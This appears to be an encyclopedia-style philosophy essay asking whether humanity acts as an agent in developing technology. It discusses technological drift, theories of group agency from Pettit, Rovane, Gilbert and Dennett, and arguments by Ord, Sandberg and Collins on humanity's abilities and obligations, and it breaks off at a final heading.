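# Whether humanity as a whole acts like an agent in developing technology

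## The question and the words needed to ask it

The idea that humanity as a whole acts like an agent in developing technology draws on two areas of philosophy. Philosophers of technology ask whether inventions follow a course that nobody steers. Philosophers of groups ask when a collection of people, such as a company or a state, can have aims of its own and act on them. Both questions arise in everyday remarks like "humanity will build it whatever anyone wants".

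Much of that talk now concerns artificial intelligence. Virtually every influential American who speaks about AI, computer scientists included, presents it as at bottom out of control, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* Scholars of technology mostly hold the opposite view, that societies shape the technologies they get. The disagreement is hard to settle as it stands, because the saying runs together four claims:

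1. Technology has a direction: over long periods, techniques pile up and capabilities grow.
2. That direction is insensitive to what most individuals wish.
3. Restraint by one party tends to fail, because others go ahead anyway.
4. Civilisation has goals of its own, and it develops technology in order to reach them.

For short, these are the direction claim, the insensitivity claim, the restraint claim and the goal claim. Someone can accept the direction and insensitivity claims but reject the goal claim, as an example shows.

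A field lies between a housing estate and a bus stop, with a paved road around the edge. A few residents cut across the field and flatten the grass, which makes it easier to walk on, so more residents cut across. By autumn a bare track runs straight from the estate to the stop. The track has a clear direction that hardly depends on any one person's wishes. A resident who loves the meadow and always takes the road has a longer walk, but the grass still wears away. Yet nothing in the field wants a track. The walkers want to catch a bus. They never met to decide on a track, and most of them never thought about it.

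Even here, "whatever anyone wants" is too strong. The track depends heavily on what the walkers want taken together, since the grass grows back if the bus company moves the stop. A fence would also end the track, and the council can put one up without changing anybody's mind about buses. A steady direction is weak evidence for the goal claim, because we would see one if civilisation were pursuing something, but also if a great many people kept choosing the most convenient solution to similar problems.

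### Agents, as-if goals and traps

An agent is a system that forms some picture of its surroundings, has aims, and uses that picture to pursue them. A commuter who hears that the trains have stopped and takes the bus instead is an agent, because she acts on new information to serve the same aim. *Group Agency* (Shussett, 2024) starts from a looser definition of agency as the capacity to act, but adds that most philosophers also require an intention behind the act, which rules out accidents. The groups under study range from two people to all of humanity. Whether one of them is a group agent, meaning a group that itself meets the conditions for being an agent, depends less on its size than on its structure and how its members interact. A company is the standard example of a group agent. The shoppers and stallholders at a street market are each agents, but together they form a non-agentive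 group.

Such a group can still behave as though it had a goal. Every morning a large city has roughly as much bread as its people will buy, though no baker knows the total. Supplying the city is an as-if goal, meaning an outcome that a system tends towards and can be described as aiming at, whether or not anything in the system represents that aim. Sandberg (2025) makes the same point about markets in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*. Self-interested trade may make a society rich, but the traders need not want general prosperity, and the market does not itself reflect.

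Many such patterns persist because they are equilibria, situations in which no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Driving on the left in Britain is an equilibrium because a driver who switches sides alone will crash. That equilibrium suits everybody, but others are bad for everyone in them.

Suppose thirty commuters can each drive or take the bus. Driving saves the driver ten minutes, whatever the others do, but each car adds one minute to the other twenty-nine commuters' journeys. So all thirty drive. Each saves ten minutes by driving but loses twenty-nine to the other cars, arriving nineteen minutes later than if all had taken the bus. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted together. A commuter who goes back to the bus alone loses ten minutes and barely eases the jam. Climate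 change is a similar problem on a far larger scale, which no one could cause alone and which, as Sandberg remarks, nobody really desires.

Unlike the traffic jam, competitive selection requires rivals. It is the process by which groups that adopt an advantageous practice displace the others or force them to copy it. Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) quotes an example from the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Heisenberg wrote that combining natural science with engineering was so successful that the nations where it flourished came to dominate, and nations whose traditions did not incline them to science then had to take it up as well. He concluded that the process had passed beyond all human control and might best be seen as a biological process on the largest scale. This conclusion goes further than his description supports, because nations acting together may be able to resist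 pressure that none can resist alone, just as the thirty commuters could agree to take the bus.

### What counts as technology

The meaning of the word "technology" has broadened. Winner notes that Webster's dictionary defined it in 1909 as the science of the industrial arts. By 1961 the definition included all the means by which a people provides itself with material goods, and by the 1970s people applied the word to so much that Winner thought it was almost meaningless.

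In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) defines technology broadly as all the information that people can pass on culturally and that helps someone achieve some end. Tractors and machine guns embody such information, as do language, sorting algorithms, double-entry bookkeeping and *Robert's Rules of Order*, the American handbook for running meetings.

If a procedure for reaching decisions is a technology, then so are treaties and inspection schemes, and a society that learns how to stop people from building a dangerous machine has in this sense advanced technologically. The direction claim, read with Bostrom's definition, therefore does not imply that people will build every machine they can.

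Bostrom does endorse the direction claim. Useful information has tended to accumulate, so that each generation starts from a more advanced point than the one before, although some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods. Bostrom prefers "technological development" to "progress" for this trend, because nothing in the concept guarantees that more capability makes life better. Nor does the trend mean that history had to run as it did. On a second run, Bostrom allows, the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or a slow trickle of invention might have taken its place. (His bolder conjecture, that continued research would eventually yield every important capability technology could provide, is a separate claim.)

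### Where the idea came from

For most of history, nobody could have said that technology was carrying humanity along, because change was too slow to notice within a lifetime and people lacked the records and archaeology to compare distant periods. The economist Robert Heilbroner, on whom Bostrom draws, found no sign in the documents of the first great kingdoms that their rulers expected material life to change. He says people began to expect science to transform it around the start of the eighteenth century, at least in the industrialising countries.

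In the same period, writers in Britain began to explain how a society could have an unplanned order. Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician living in London, published the poem *The Grumbling Hive* in 1705. In the poem, a rich community of bees sets out to purge itself of vice, and the reform ruins it. Mandeville reprinted it in 1714 in *The Fable of the Bees*, subtitled *Private Vices, Publick Benefits*. He argued that prosperity depends on self-interest and even on vice, and very little on public spirit. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* explains, this was only partly a theory of unplanned order, because Mandeville also credited "skillful politicians" with using pride and shame to produce good behaviour. Followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek later developed the idea of spontaneous order, drawing more on Mandeville's account of how norms and institutions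 evolve gradually.

In 1776 Adam Smith, whom Mandeville influenced, gave the idea its most famous image when he wrote that a merchant who seeks only private gain serves the public as if led by an invisible hand. Nine years earlier, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, Adam Ferguson had extended the idea from commerce to institutions. He argued that people trying to remove an inconvenience or gain an immediate advantage arrive at results they did not foresee, and that nations therefore stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". According to *Ferguson and the Unintended Emergence of Social Order*, he was arguing against the belief that forms of government come from individual reasoning or from the foresight of a great lawgiver.

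Mandeville, Smith and Ferguson explained how real choices by many people can add up to an outcome that none of them chose. They were not writing about machines. The same explanation fits the track that people wear across a field by walking over it.

Winwood Reade, a British writer and traveller, put the idea more strongly in *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872). He argued that natural law governs everything, so praying for rain makes no more sense than praying for the sun to set at noon. He thought statistics showed that this applies to human conduct too, because even actions that spring from caprice or passion are, in aggregate, independent of the human will. He concluded that man is free as an individual but "as a species, the offspring of necessity". The statistics support a weaker conclusion. A steady rate of some behaviour shows that personal quirks cancel out in a large population, but the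 rate may still change when a law or a price does.

In the twentieth century the subject became technology itself. The French thinker Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, meaning all the rational and maximally efficient methods in every field of activity, not just machinery. Ellul held that technique had become autonomous, that it followed its own laws, and that human autonomy could not survive beside it. Winner took Ellul as a starting point and used "autonomous technology" as a label for every view on which technology has somehow escaped human control. Winner found the idea bizarre on its face, but it had attracted so many sober people, from Ralph Waldo Emerson to Heisenberg, that he thought it must be a response to something real.

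One of Winner's best cases comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps (now usually called the Skolt Sámi), reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the region for fishing trips. The herders saw its uses and bought their own. With snowmobiles they could do the annual round-up in a single operation, so they no longer stayed close to the animals through the winter, and the reindeer went wild. The herds then shrank, possibly because the chase put too much strain on pregnant females. Machines and fuel cost cash, which forced many families to sell their stock and leave herding, and a highly egalitarian community very quickly became hierarchical.

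Each purchase was deliberate and sensible, but nobody chose the hierarchy that resulted. Winner calls this technological drift, in which many innovations, each adopted for narrow reasons, interact and take a society somewhere no one chose. One small community that adopted a machine invented by others cannot show how technology develops everywhere. It does show that the herders had little control over the result even though they were free to choose at every step, and that the result can be explained without treating them as a single agent with its own aims.

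Writers on humanity's long-term future have since made a more hopeful version of the goal claim. Sandberg observes that scholars of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster) tend to treat civilisation as an actor in its own right. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, compares humanity to an adolescent, newly powerful and not yet wise, and speaks of humanity across all time as a group agent with virtues and vices such as patience or imprudence. He leaves open how literally to take this, since the language may just be a way to diagnose weaknesses. His view still differs considerably from Ellul's, because it allows for humanity to mature, while in Ellul's account technique leaves people no room to govern themselves.

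### Responsibility and what can be changed

Sandberg turns Reade's aphorism into an explicit argument that nobody is to blame. In this argument, general laws of sociology, economics, game theory or ecology fix the patterns of humanity's collective behaviour, whatever its members intend. The behaviour simply happens, so it deserves neither praise nor blame. The argument compares humanity to a gas, whose molecules collide in ways too complicated to follow but whose pressure and temperature obey simple laws. Physicists speak of scale separation when the large pattern can be described without the small details, and market equilibria and economic growth seem to have some of it.

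Sandberg rejects the argument, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper. History depends heavily on ideas, ideas start with individuals, and no one can predict an idea before somebody has had it. A small event can also alter the whole, as a single slipping grain of rock can start an earthquake. The outcome of the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which created the International Monetary Fund and made the dollar the world's reserve currency, depended a good deal on who attended and on chance. Such examples refute the claim that all collective behaviour works like a gas, but they do not settle whether technology does, since the details may cancel out more often there than in diplomacy. Nor does the unpredictability of history show that anyone can steer it.

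Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, used this excuse. He told the Nuremberg tribunal that nothing could stop "unleashed technology and science" from finishing their destruction of mankind, and in his memoirs he partly blamed technology for the scale of the regime's crimes. Winner finds the defence intelligible but unjustifiable. The economist Seymour Melman objected on practical grounds to talking this way at all. He argued that people can be captives only of other people, and that a theory that treats them as captives of their weapons distracts from finding out who decides and how.

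Winner grants much of this, but thinks that naming the people in charge leaves something out. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he adds the question "What governs?" to "Who governs?", asking whether there are conditions that constrain an advanced society whoever holds power. If there are, replacing the decision-makers will disappoint, and reformers would do better to work on the conditions. People still bear some blame, though not equally. The resident who walks across the grass bears very little for the track, while the councillors who could have voted for a fence bear rather more.

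## What makes a group of people an agent

An influential account of group agency comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who begin with a very simple agent. A small robot moves around a table top, scanning the glasses and bottles on it. When one has fallen over, the robot rolls up to it, grips it and stands it upright. List and Pettit count the robot as an agent because it meets three conditions:

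1. It has representational states, which register how things are (this bottle is on its side).
2. It has motivational states, which specify how things should be (bottles stand upright).
3. It can process these states and act on them, so that it steps in when the world does not match the goal.

Representational and motivational states are beliefs and desires in their simplest form. The conditions don't require consciousness or a brain, so a group might meet them. They also allow for mistakes. The robot may misperceive a bottle in bad lighting, or knock a glass off the edge while trying to set it upright, but it is still an agent if it is reliable in normal circumstances.

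### Coping with changed circumstances

A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, yet it seems odd to call it an agent. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) argues that it lacks the flexibility of a robot that does qualify as an agent. The sunflower copes with little besides the changing angle of the sun, while the robot adapts to objects of different shapes and sizes at different distances. To find out whether something is an agent, then, we should ask whether it would look for another way to reach the same goal if circumstances changed.

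Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain into the sea to rescue a child whom none of them could reach alone. They act together and on purpose, but Pettit does not count them as a group agent. The group has no organisation beyond this one rescue, so nothing about it determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had all been hiking and the child was stuck on a crumbling cliff. We can only guess what helpful individuals would do. A lifeboat service, by contrast, has crews, training and a procedure for deciding which boat to launch, so there is a fact about what it would do in a different storm, and this can remain true after the present crew has left.

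Pettit calls this ability purposive flexibility, and it is the first of five elements in his account. Ant colonies have it too, since they keep themselves going through changes in nest sites, food sources and enemies. But each ant does its part more or less mechanically. Pettit assumes that people never form an agent in that way, because others can hold a person responsible for whatever they contribute to a group's purpose, so the contribution cannot be a mere reflex.

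Human group agents therefore need a second element, which Pettit calls acquiescence. Members acquiesce when they knowingly play their own parts and accept that others will play theirs, even if they don't do so freely. Someone who takes a factory job to avoid starving still acquiesces, even if they don't care whether the company succeeds. They only need to foresee that their work will help the company run, much as a mountaineer foresees a risk to his health without wanting it.

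People can be responsible for their actions without knowing what they are contributing to. The residents who wore the track across the field were each responsible for their own steps, even if they didn't know they were making a track. Pettit could reply that such people are not members of a group agent, and he does say that we would hardly count people as members unless they foresaw that they were contributing to its performance. That reply makes acquiescence partly a matter of what "member" means. It leaves open whether a large population could work like an ant colony without anyone in it realising.

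### Three directors and an inconsistent majority

People who are willing to play their parts still need to know what those parts are. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes proposed that a group could authorise a single spokesperson to settle its aims and beliefs and assign the tasks. Authorising a voice in this way is Pettit's third element. The spokesperson decides what the group thinks rather than reporting what it already thinks, and the decision holds because the members acquiesce.

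Pettit concedes, though, that if one person decides everything, it is natural to see the only agent as a dictator with many helpers. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, goes further and denies that a group under a dictator is an agent at all, since its attitudes are simply the dictator's. Other groups construct a voice together, which is Pettit's fourth element. Hobbes thought that they could do this by majority vote, but majority voting can produce contradictions even when every voter is consistent.

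Suppose the three directors of a company, A, B and C, have to decide whether to build a chemical plant. They agree that the company should build it if and only if it is both safe and needed.

| | Is it safe? | Is it needed? | So should we build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. By two votes to one, the board holds that the plant is safe, that it is needed, and that the company should not build it. This happens because different majorities accept the two premises. A and B think the plant is safe, A and C think it is needed, and only A thinks both. Judges can run into the same problem when a defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it.

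Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. A group may have to choose between following its members' views on every question and being rational as a whole. The board has only four consistent sets of answers. It can say yes to everything, say no to everything, reject the plant only because it is unsafe, or reject it only because it is not needed. Each set departs from the majority on at least one question, so the board can be consistent only by adopting an answer that most directors reject.

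One solution is the premise-based procedure, in which the board votes on safety and need, and those votes determine whether to build. The company then builds the plant, although two of its three directors think it should not. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the board votes only on whether to build, and it rejects the plant. But the board then has no settled view on what is wrong with the plant. This matters because engineers might be able to fix a safety problem but could not create a need. Moen notes that the group then lacks beliefs we would expect an agent to have.

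Pettit illustrates a more flexible approach with a straw-vote procedure. The directors vote on each question in turn and check the result against their earlier votes. If they find a contradiction, they discuss which of the conflicting answers to give up. They might decide that the safety evidence is weaker than it looked, or that they should build after all. If nobody will give way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

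The board could also require a larger majority, adopting an answer only if more than two-thirds of the directors give it. For the board to adopt all three contradictory answers, fewer than a third of the directors could dissent from each. All the dissenters together would then make up less than the whole board, so at least one director would have to accept all three answers. No consistent director does, so the contradiction cannot arise. But with three directors, this rule requires unanimity, and A, B and C do not all agree on any of the questions. The board would be consistent only because it had no view on safety, need or building.

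According to Pettit, a similar problem threatens roughly any procedure, not just majority voting, that determines a group's view on each question from its members' views on that same question. He concludes that a group agent has to form "a mind of its own".

This shows that we cannot always discover a board's view on building by asking the directors whether they would build. But the board's view still comes from the directors, because under the premise-based procedure their six votes on safety and need settle the matter. The group's attitudes are distinct from its members' in that they can differ on a given question, and this requires nothing beyond the members and the way they organise themselves.

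### Promises and the charge of fiction

Pettit's fifth element is a capacity for commitment. Suppose a man says he intends to help a friend move house, then doesn't turn up. He might offer the excuse that he had misjudged his own mind, or that he had changed it. In Pettit's terms, avowing the intention would have ruled out the first excuse, and pledging it would have ruled out both.

A group with an authorised voice cannot excuse itself by saying that it misjudged its own mind. When the board announces that the company intends to build, the announcement creates that intention, so there was no earlier intention for the board to misread. The company can also pledge to build by signing a contract. It then has a reason to keep its word because being trusted is valuable, and the other party can take it to court if it breaks the contract. Pettit thinks that any group with the other four elements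 will have the capacity to commit itself in these ways, and that companies need it to deal with customers, creditors and workers.

An individualist may accept all of this and still regard the company's beliefs and intentions as useful fictions. People carry out everything the company does, and they have their own beliefs and desires and follow certain rules. On this view, describing the people and the rules explains all of the company's behavior, so we don't need to suppose that the company has a mind too. "The company wants to expand" is a convenient shorthand, like "the average family has 1.8 children".

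Pettit can reply that a company's view is not just shorthand for its directors' views, because a board can adopt a conclusion that most of them reject. The company also has a pattern of attitudes that it would revise in orderly ways as circumstances changed, and it can make commitments on which others rely. We make sense of its behaviour as we do a person's, by filling in beliefs that nobody has stated. If the company accepts that demand is rising and that rising demand calls for a second plant, we expect it to conclude that it needs one. This reply is strong against the idea that group attitudes are averages, but weaker against an individualist who is willing to describe every vote, rule and conversation, because talk of the company's attitudes may add only convenience to that longer description.

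On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's interpretationist view, an agent is anything whose behaviour we can best explain and predict by treating it as an agent. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and the system's physical make-up, and so can predict that a keyboard full of water will fail. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed, so we expect pressing the L key to produce an L. From the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly.

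Dennett's favourite example is a chess computer. Predicting its next move from its circuits would be impractical, but a decent player can often predict it by assuming that the computer knows the rules and is trying to win. Deborah Tollefsen, another defender of group agency, applies this reasoning to organisations. She argues that we miss real patterns in social life if we look only at individual beliefs and desires. On this view, if the intentional stance is the best way to predict a company, there is no further question about whether the company is really an agent.

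Moen accepts this standard for the sake of argument but thinks that groups often fail it because their members vote strategically. Suppose the three directors use the premise-based procedure, and B cares most about stopping the plant. B believes the plant is safe, but an honest vote would get it built, so B votes that it is unsafe. The board then judges the plant unsafe by two votes to one, although two of the three directors believe it is safe. If C reasons the same way and votes that the plant is not needed, the board will also reject the need for it, against the majority's real opinion.

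An observer who treated the board as a single agent would expect its beliefs to follow the evidence, and would be puzzled when new evidence of safety did not change B's vote. Someone who knew what each director wanted would understand why. Moen concludes that the intentional stance is a reliable guide to groups only under ideal circumstances.

This is a serious problem for predicting how groups form their beliefs, but a smaller one for predicting what they do next. Once the board has declared the plant unsafe, the company will probably cancel the building contracts, whatever B privately thinks. People also persuade themselves of convenient falsehoods, and we still treat them as agents. Moen argues that this comparison fails because a group, unlike an individual, consists of several agents.

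### Rovane and Gilbert

Carol Rovane (2014) argues that every agent, even a single human being, is the product of a commitment to rational unity, meaning an effort to bring a body of thoughts into a consistent whole and act on what they jointly support. People usually make this effort within one human life, but they can also make it within part of a life or across the lives of several people, and in each case the result is an agent.

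Her standard for groups is stricter than Pettit's. She finds it odd to start with votes and then repair the contradictions they produce. People who vote the same way often do so for different reasons, which will lead them to disagree on the next question. A group that really deliberates pools all its members' relevant thoughts and asks what would be best in light of them all. Her example, in a later paper, is a philosophy department designing its PhD programme. If the members simply vote, a student who asks why a course is compulsory can only be told that the vote went that way. If they reason through the requirements as one, the department can give its reasons, even though no single member did all of the reasoning.

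Rovane concludes that if some of a professor's thoughts belong to the department's point of view, the agent that remains is somewhat smaller than a whole human being. List and Pettit hold both that group agents are real and that their members remain complete individual agents, a combination Rovane thinks is unstable. But people often reason on behalf of an employer and then weigh the result against their own conscience, which suggests that one person can hold both points of view together. Rovane does not offer her account as a realistic model for most political decisions or for very large groups, but she does use it as a standard. In her view, the further a group's actual workings are from it, the weaker the grounds for calling the group an agent.

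Margaret Gilbert starts with two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to complain, as a stranger who happened to be on the same path would not be. Gilbert explains the difference by a joint commitment, which arises when each person openly expresses readiness to do something with the other as a body, and which neither can cancel alone. People can also commit jointly to a belief, so a committee may hold a view that none of its members personally shares.

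Joint commitment explains why members have obligations to each other, which matter less in Pettit's and Rovane's accounts. But it requires less flexibility than those accounts do. The two walkers share a commitment, but they may have no procedure for deciding what to do if the bridge is down. By Pettit's standard, they are acting jointly, like the rescuers on the beach, but are not yet a group agent.

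### A company, a mob and a market

The accounts agree about some groups and differ about others. The table applies them to an ordinary company, a crowd that storms a bakery during a bread shortage, and the world coffee market.

| Account | Company | Mob | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettit | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Rovane | Agent only so far as its members reason as one | Not an agent | Not an agent |
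| Gilbert | Agent if its members have a joint commitment | Usually not an agent | Not an agent |
| Dennett | Agent if treating it as one predicts best | Briefly, at most | Doubtful |
| Fiction view | Useful shorthand | Useful shorthand | Useful shorthand |

The company is a strong candidate for agency because it has a board, standing procedures and a legal identity that survives changes of staff. Rovane's test is the hardest for it to pass, because a firm whose sales and safety departments never compare their reasons may have very little rational unity. Gilbert's account fits a small board better than a workforce of fifty thousand, many of whom may have agreed only to do a job for pay.

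The mob has no procedure for deciding what to do as a group, though it may look more united than the company because everyone in it is shouting the same thing. A police commander might do well for ten minutes by treating it as one opponent that wants to get through the bakery door. But if word spreads that the flour is really at the docks, some people will run there, some will stay and others will go home. For Gilbert, the answer depends on how the crowd formed. People who openly agreed in the square to march on the bakery together may have a joint commitment, while people who merely followed the noise do not. The crowd could still become an agent if it chose a committee, authorised it to negotiate and stuck to the terms.

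The coffee market is a harder case because, unlike the mob, it seems to adapt to many different circumstances. If frost destroys part of a harvest, the price rises, some drinkers switch to tea and growers elsewhere plant more. But the participants do not knowingly play parts in a market's plan, no spokesperson settles what the market believes, and nobody can hold it to a promise. List and Pettit treat talk of what "the market" demands as metaphorical shorthand for a pattern in what people believe and do.

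Dennett's standard gives a less certain answer. He is willing to take the intentional stance even towards plants, which we can describe as wanting to blossom in spring. Traders often speak similarly of the market, saying that it "expects" a poor harvest. But Dennett holds that the stance is justified only when it gives predictive power that no other strategy can. For coffee, an economist can usually predict the rise in price from supply and demand, without supposing the market wants anything. The market then has at most an as-if goal, and the agents are the people and companies trading in it.

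## Whether humanity as a whole passes the tests

People often speak of humanity as they would of a company, although it has no governing body. They say, for example, that it eradicated smallpox and is now warming the planet. Philosophers have interpreted such talk in three ways: as a useful device, as a sign that civilisation is slowly becoming an agent, and as a description of something that is not an agent but can still do things.

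The word "humanity" is ambiguous. Finneron-Burns notes in *'Humanity'* that its dictionary meaning is all living human beings, but that philosophers often seem to mean something more like a corporate entity, which would stay the same thing even if new people replaced every one of its members. A company survives a complete change of staff because its rules and contracts continue. If humanity is more than the people now alive, something must likewise keep it the same entity as its members change.

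### Humanity as an adolescent

In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity*, Ord uses "humanity" to mean the hundred billion people who came before us, the nearly eight billion alive when he wrote in 2020, and everyone yet to be born. He compares humanity to an adolescent, partly because of its age. A typical species lasts about a million years and ours is about 200,000 years old, which makes it roughly as far along as a sixteen-year-old who will live to eighty. He also argues that humanity, like many adolescents, grabs short-term benefits and neglects long-term harms.

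In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the systematic strengths and weaknesses in humanity's ability to flourish "civilizational virtues and vices". If humanity let its defences against pandemics run down after every quiet decade, it would be imprudent, whatever the character of individual people. Ord also suggests that our treatment of animals and the environment may reveal a collective lack of compassion and stewardship.

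Ord concedes that humanity is "not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply about what to do, compete constantly, and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. But he thinks this is true of all collective agents, and we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. He takes humanity's perspective to ask what people could accomplish together and what responsibilities they share. This perspective reveals options that are easy to miss when each person asks only "what should I do?", such as setting aside some of the gains from technology to guard against its risks.

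The comparison with a company is weak if we take it literally. Directors who disagree can vote to settle the company's view, but most disagreements within humanity never reach a vote, and the dead and the unborn cannot take part in any procedure. Ord's device can still be useful even if humanity is not literally an agent. A household can live beyond its means even if nobody in it drew up a budget, and saying so identifies a problem that no single receipt would show. The device is misleading when it suggests a remedy that only a person could carry out. An impatient teenager can resolve to be more patient, but nobody can make that resolution for humanity.

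### Civilisation as an agent in the making

Sandberg asks whether civilisation could have such virtues in a more literal sense. He defines a civilisation as a cohesive, long-lasting social structure that is highly coordinated across time and space, and that changes its environment in an organised way for systematic, persistent reasons. Its institutions can change. Japan, for example, transformed itself in the nineteenth-century Meiji Restoration but arguably remained the same civilisation.

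Sandberg begins by arguing that civilisations differ in character. Viking colonists wintered abroad and settled when an opportunity arose, classical Greek city-states planned their colonies, and the Chinese empire grew mainly by absorbing and governing its neighbours. He thinks these differences reflect different attitudes to risk and future gains, as well as different ways of combining individuals' contributions. He concludes that global civilisation plausibly has a character too, and could have had a different one. But the world as a whole has nothing comparable to a Greek city's way of deciding to found a colony. Character also doesn't guarantee agency, since the coffee market may be volatile for decades without being an agent.

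Sandberg then defends the idea that civilisation could act for reasons. He has already rejected the view that general laws fix its behaviour. The opposite objection is that its behaviour is just an unpredictable sum of individual actions, with too little structure to reflect any reasoning. He replies that people build institutions to reduce uncertainty, and that large ones can produce integrated action on the scale of a civilisation, as the Catholic Church did in medieval Europe.

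His best example is the way civilisation became greener. Scientists noticed environmental risks, and activists and intellectuals brought them to public attention. National and international organisations then deliberated, passed laws, signed treaties and paid for remedies. The members' pooled understanding became part of institutions that guide what people do next. This looks much like an agent noticing a problem and responding to it. It also shows how a civilisation could have a virtue that few of its members have. Science can correct its mistakes even if individual researchers are biased and stubborn, because its routines remove errors that those researchers would have kept.

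For autonomy, Sandberg also requires that an agent control its actions through rational reflection and its own choices. He calls humanity's present capacity for this "questionable". Humanity's institutions allow it to reflect, but in a world of separate states they have too little control over what it does. He still sees fragments of autonomy in bodies such as the International Court of Justice and in agreements such as the Montreal Protocol and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

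Finally, Sandberg argues that these fragments could grow. Humanity becomes more autonomous the more reliably it reflects on its reasons and acts on deeply held values. This doesn't require a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, since a person can be autonomous while having conflicting impulses. He thinks artificial intelligence might help people coordinate well enough for humanity to become autonomous, though he also lists the loss of human autonomy among the main threats from AI.

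Sandberg's definition of a civilisation is the weak point because it requires a high degree of coordination, so calling humanity a civilisation in this sense already assumes much of what he needs to show. He admits that it is debatable whether enough coordination exists today, and says that a global civilisation might only come into existence later. The greening example has the same problem, because two governments can read the same climate report and one can close its coal mines while the other opens new ones. Sandberg makes a good case that humanity could become an agent, but a much weaker case that it already is one.

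### What humanity is able to do

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, assumes the opposite, that humanity is a group but not an agent. She adopts Rovane's test for group agency, a commitment to rational unity. Humanity has made no such commitment, and neither have "carbon emitters" or "participants in the global economy". Collins still argues that humanity has abilities, including the ability to make the Earth uninhabitable and probably the ability to alleviate global warming. She gives three reasons, each of which gives some support but is not conclusive.

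One is relationality, meaning that the outcome depends on how people's actions fit together. A holidaymaker can pollute by flying only if others sell tickets, and the sellers need passengers. Adding up what each person could do alone would leave out these connections, which are facts about the group.

Collins also points to multiple realisability, meaning that different combinations of individual abilities can give the group the same ability. Suppose one woman can no longer afford to fly, but someone else acquires the means to cut down a forest. Their individual abilities have changed, but humanity can still ruin the climate. If we spoke only of individual abilities, we would need a new description whenever anyone's abilities changed.

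Collins's remaining reason is explanatory power. She thinks an ability of the whole group gives a more unified explanation of global warming than a list of what billions of drivers, farmers and shareholders could each do, because people did not exercise their individual abilities in isolation.

One objection is that we also say Krakatoa is able to erupt, and nobody thinks volcanoes have abilities in the sense that people do. In reply, Collins imagines a passage through a forest. It might be a quirk of how the plants grew, or thousands of walkers might have worn it over the years without coordinating. We care which is true, and the word "ability" lets us mark the difference. The walkers are agents, and their choices made the passage, even though the group is not an agent. The same goes for the residents who wore a track across the field.

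She then defines a non-agentive group as able to produce an outcome if and only if each member can do something that forms part of a pattern of behaviour across the group, and that pattern would robustly secure the outcome. "Robustly" excludes flukes. Fifty philosophers at a conference can each throw a dart at the board, but they are not able to all hit the bull's eye as a group, because in most similar situations at least one would miss. The members don't have to know about the pattern, and doing one's part may just mean staying out of the way.

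By this definition, humanity can do many things that it will never do, such as having everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. Collins welcomes this result because it rules out inability as an excuse when people are merely unwilling. For example, humanity can slow warming, because warming would slow if everybody did their part in cutting emissions.

But will is not the only thing that can be missing. Imagine a vault that opens when ten strangers in ten countries each type a particular digit at noon. Each of them can type the digit, so Collins's definition implies that together they can open the vault, even if none of them has ever heard of it. Her argument therefore refutes "nobody can stop it" when that means that no combination of human choices would stop it. It leaves open whether people could find the right combination, or trust one another enough to try it.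 (Even the claim that the ability belongs to the group is open to dispute. Albertzart (2025), in *Joint abilities*, questions the dominant view that a joint ability is an ability of a plurality of agents.)

### Able but not obliged

Most philosophers who grant abilities to groups like humanity also grant them obligations. Collins does not, and her argument is short:

1. A non-agentive group cannot make decisions.
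2. Only something that can make decisions can have obligations.
3. So a non-agentive group has no obligations.

For the first premise, suppose that every human decides to halt climate change. Collins argues that humanity has still not decided, because each person had the final say over their own decision and humanity controlled none of these decisions. Saying that humanity decided also adds nothing to the explanation that each human decided. A majority's decision counts as the group's only if the group has a rule to that effect, and having such a rule implies the commitment that makes a group an agent.

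Collins thinks persuasion makes no difference. If people on an internet forum argue one another into cutting their emissions, each of them still decides individually. Conditional promises, such as "I'll give up flying if you will", seem a stronger case, because what each person does then depends on both. She compares this to a driver who decides to turn left if the car ahead does. The turn depends on both drivers' decisions, but the driver ahead has not helped to decide it and may not even know about it. If people made their promises openly, they would know about each other's decisions, but in her view the exchange would still be a series of causes rather than a single decision.

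This premise is hard to refute, partly because if a group acquired a rule for deciding, Collins would reclassify it as an agent, and it would no longer be a counterexample. This hardly matters for humanity, since nobody has proposed a rule by which it now decides anything.

The second premise is more controversial. Collins defends it by pointing out that we give orders to adults and make claims on companies and states, but not on infants or volcanoes, which cannot decide to comply. On this view, infants lack obligations altogether, rather than having obligations they are excused from. Someone who misses a meeting because the lift broke down still owes an apology or an explanation, whereas a baby who cries through a wedding owes nothing. Above all, Collins thinks that the function of an obligation is to guide action by prompting decisions.

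She asks us to imagine God or aliens blasting "halt climate change" from a giant loudspeaker. Anyone who heard it would feel that it demanded more than they could do, and there would be nobody else to take it up. So humanity probably can alleviate global warming but has no obligation to. The obligations belong to particular agents, such as a holidaymaker who may have to fly less or a diplomat who may have to negotiate in good faith.

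### Can duties fall on everyone together?

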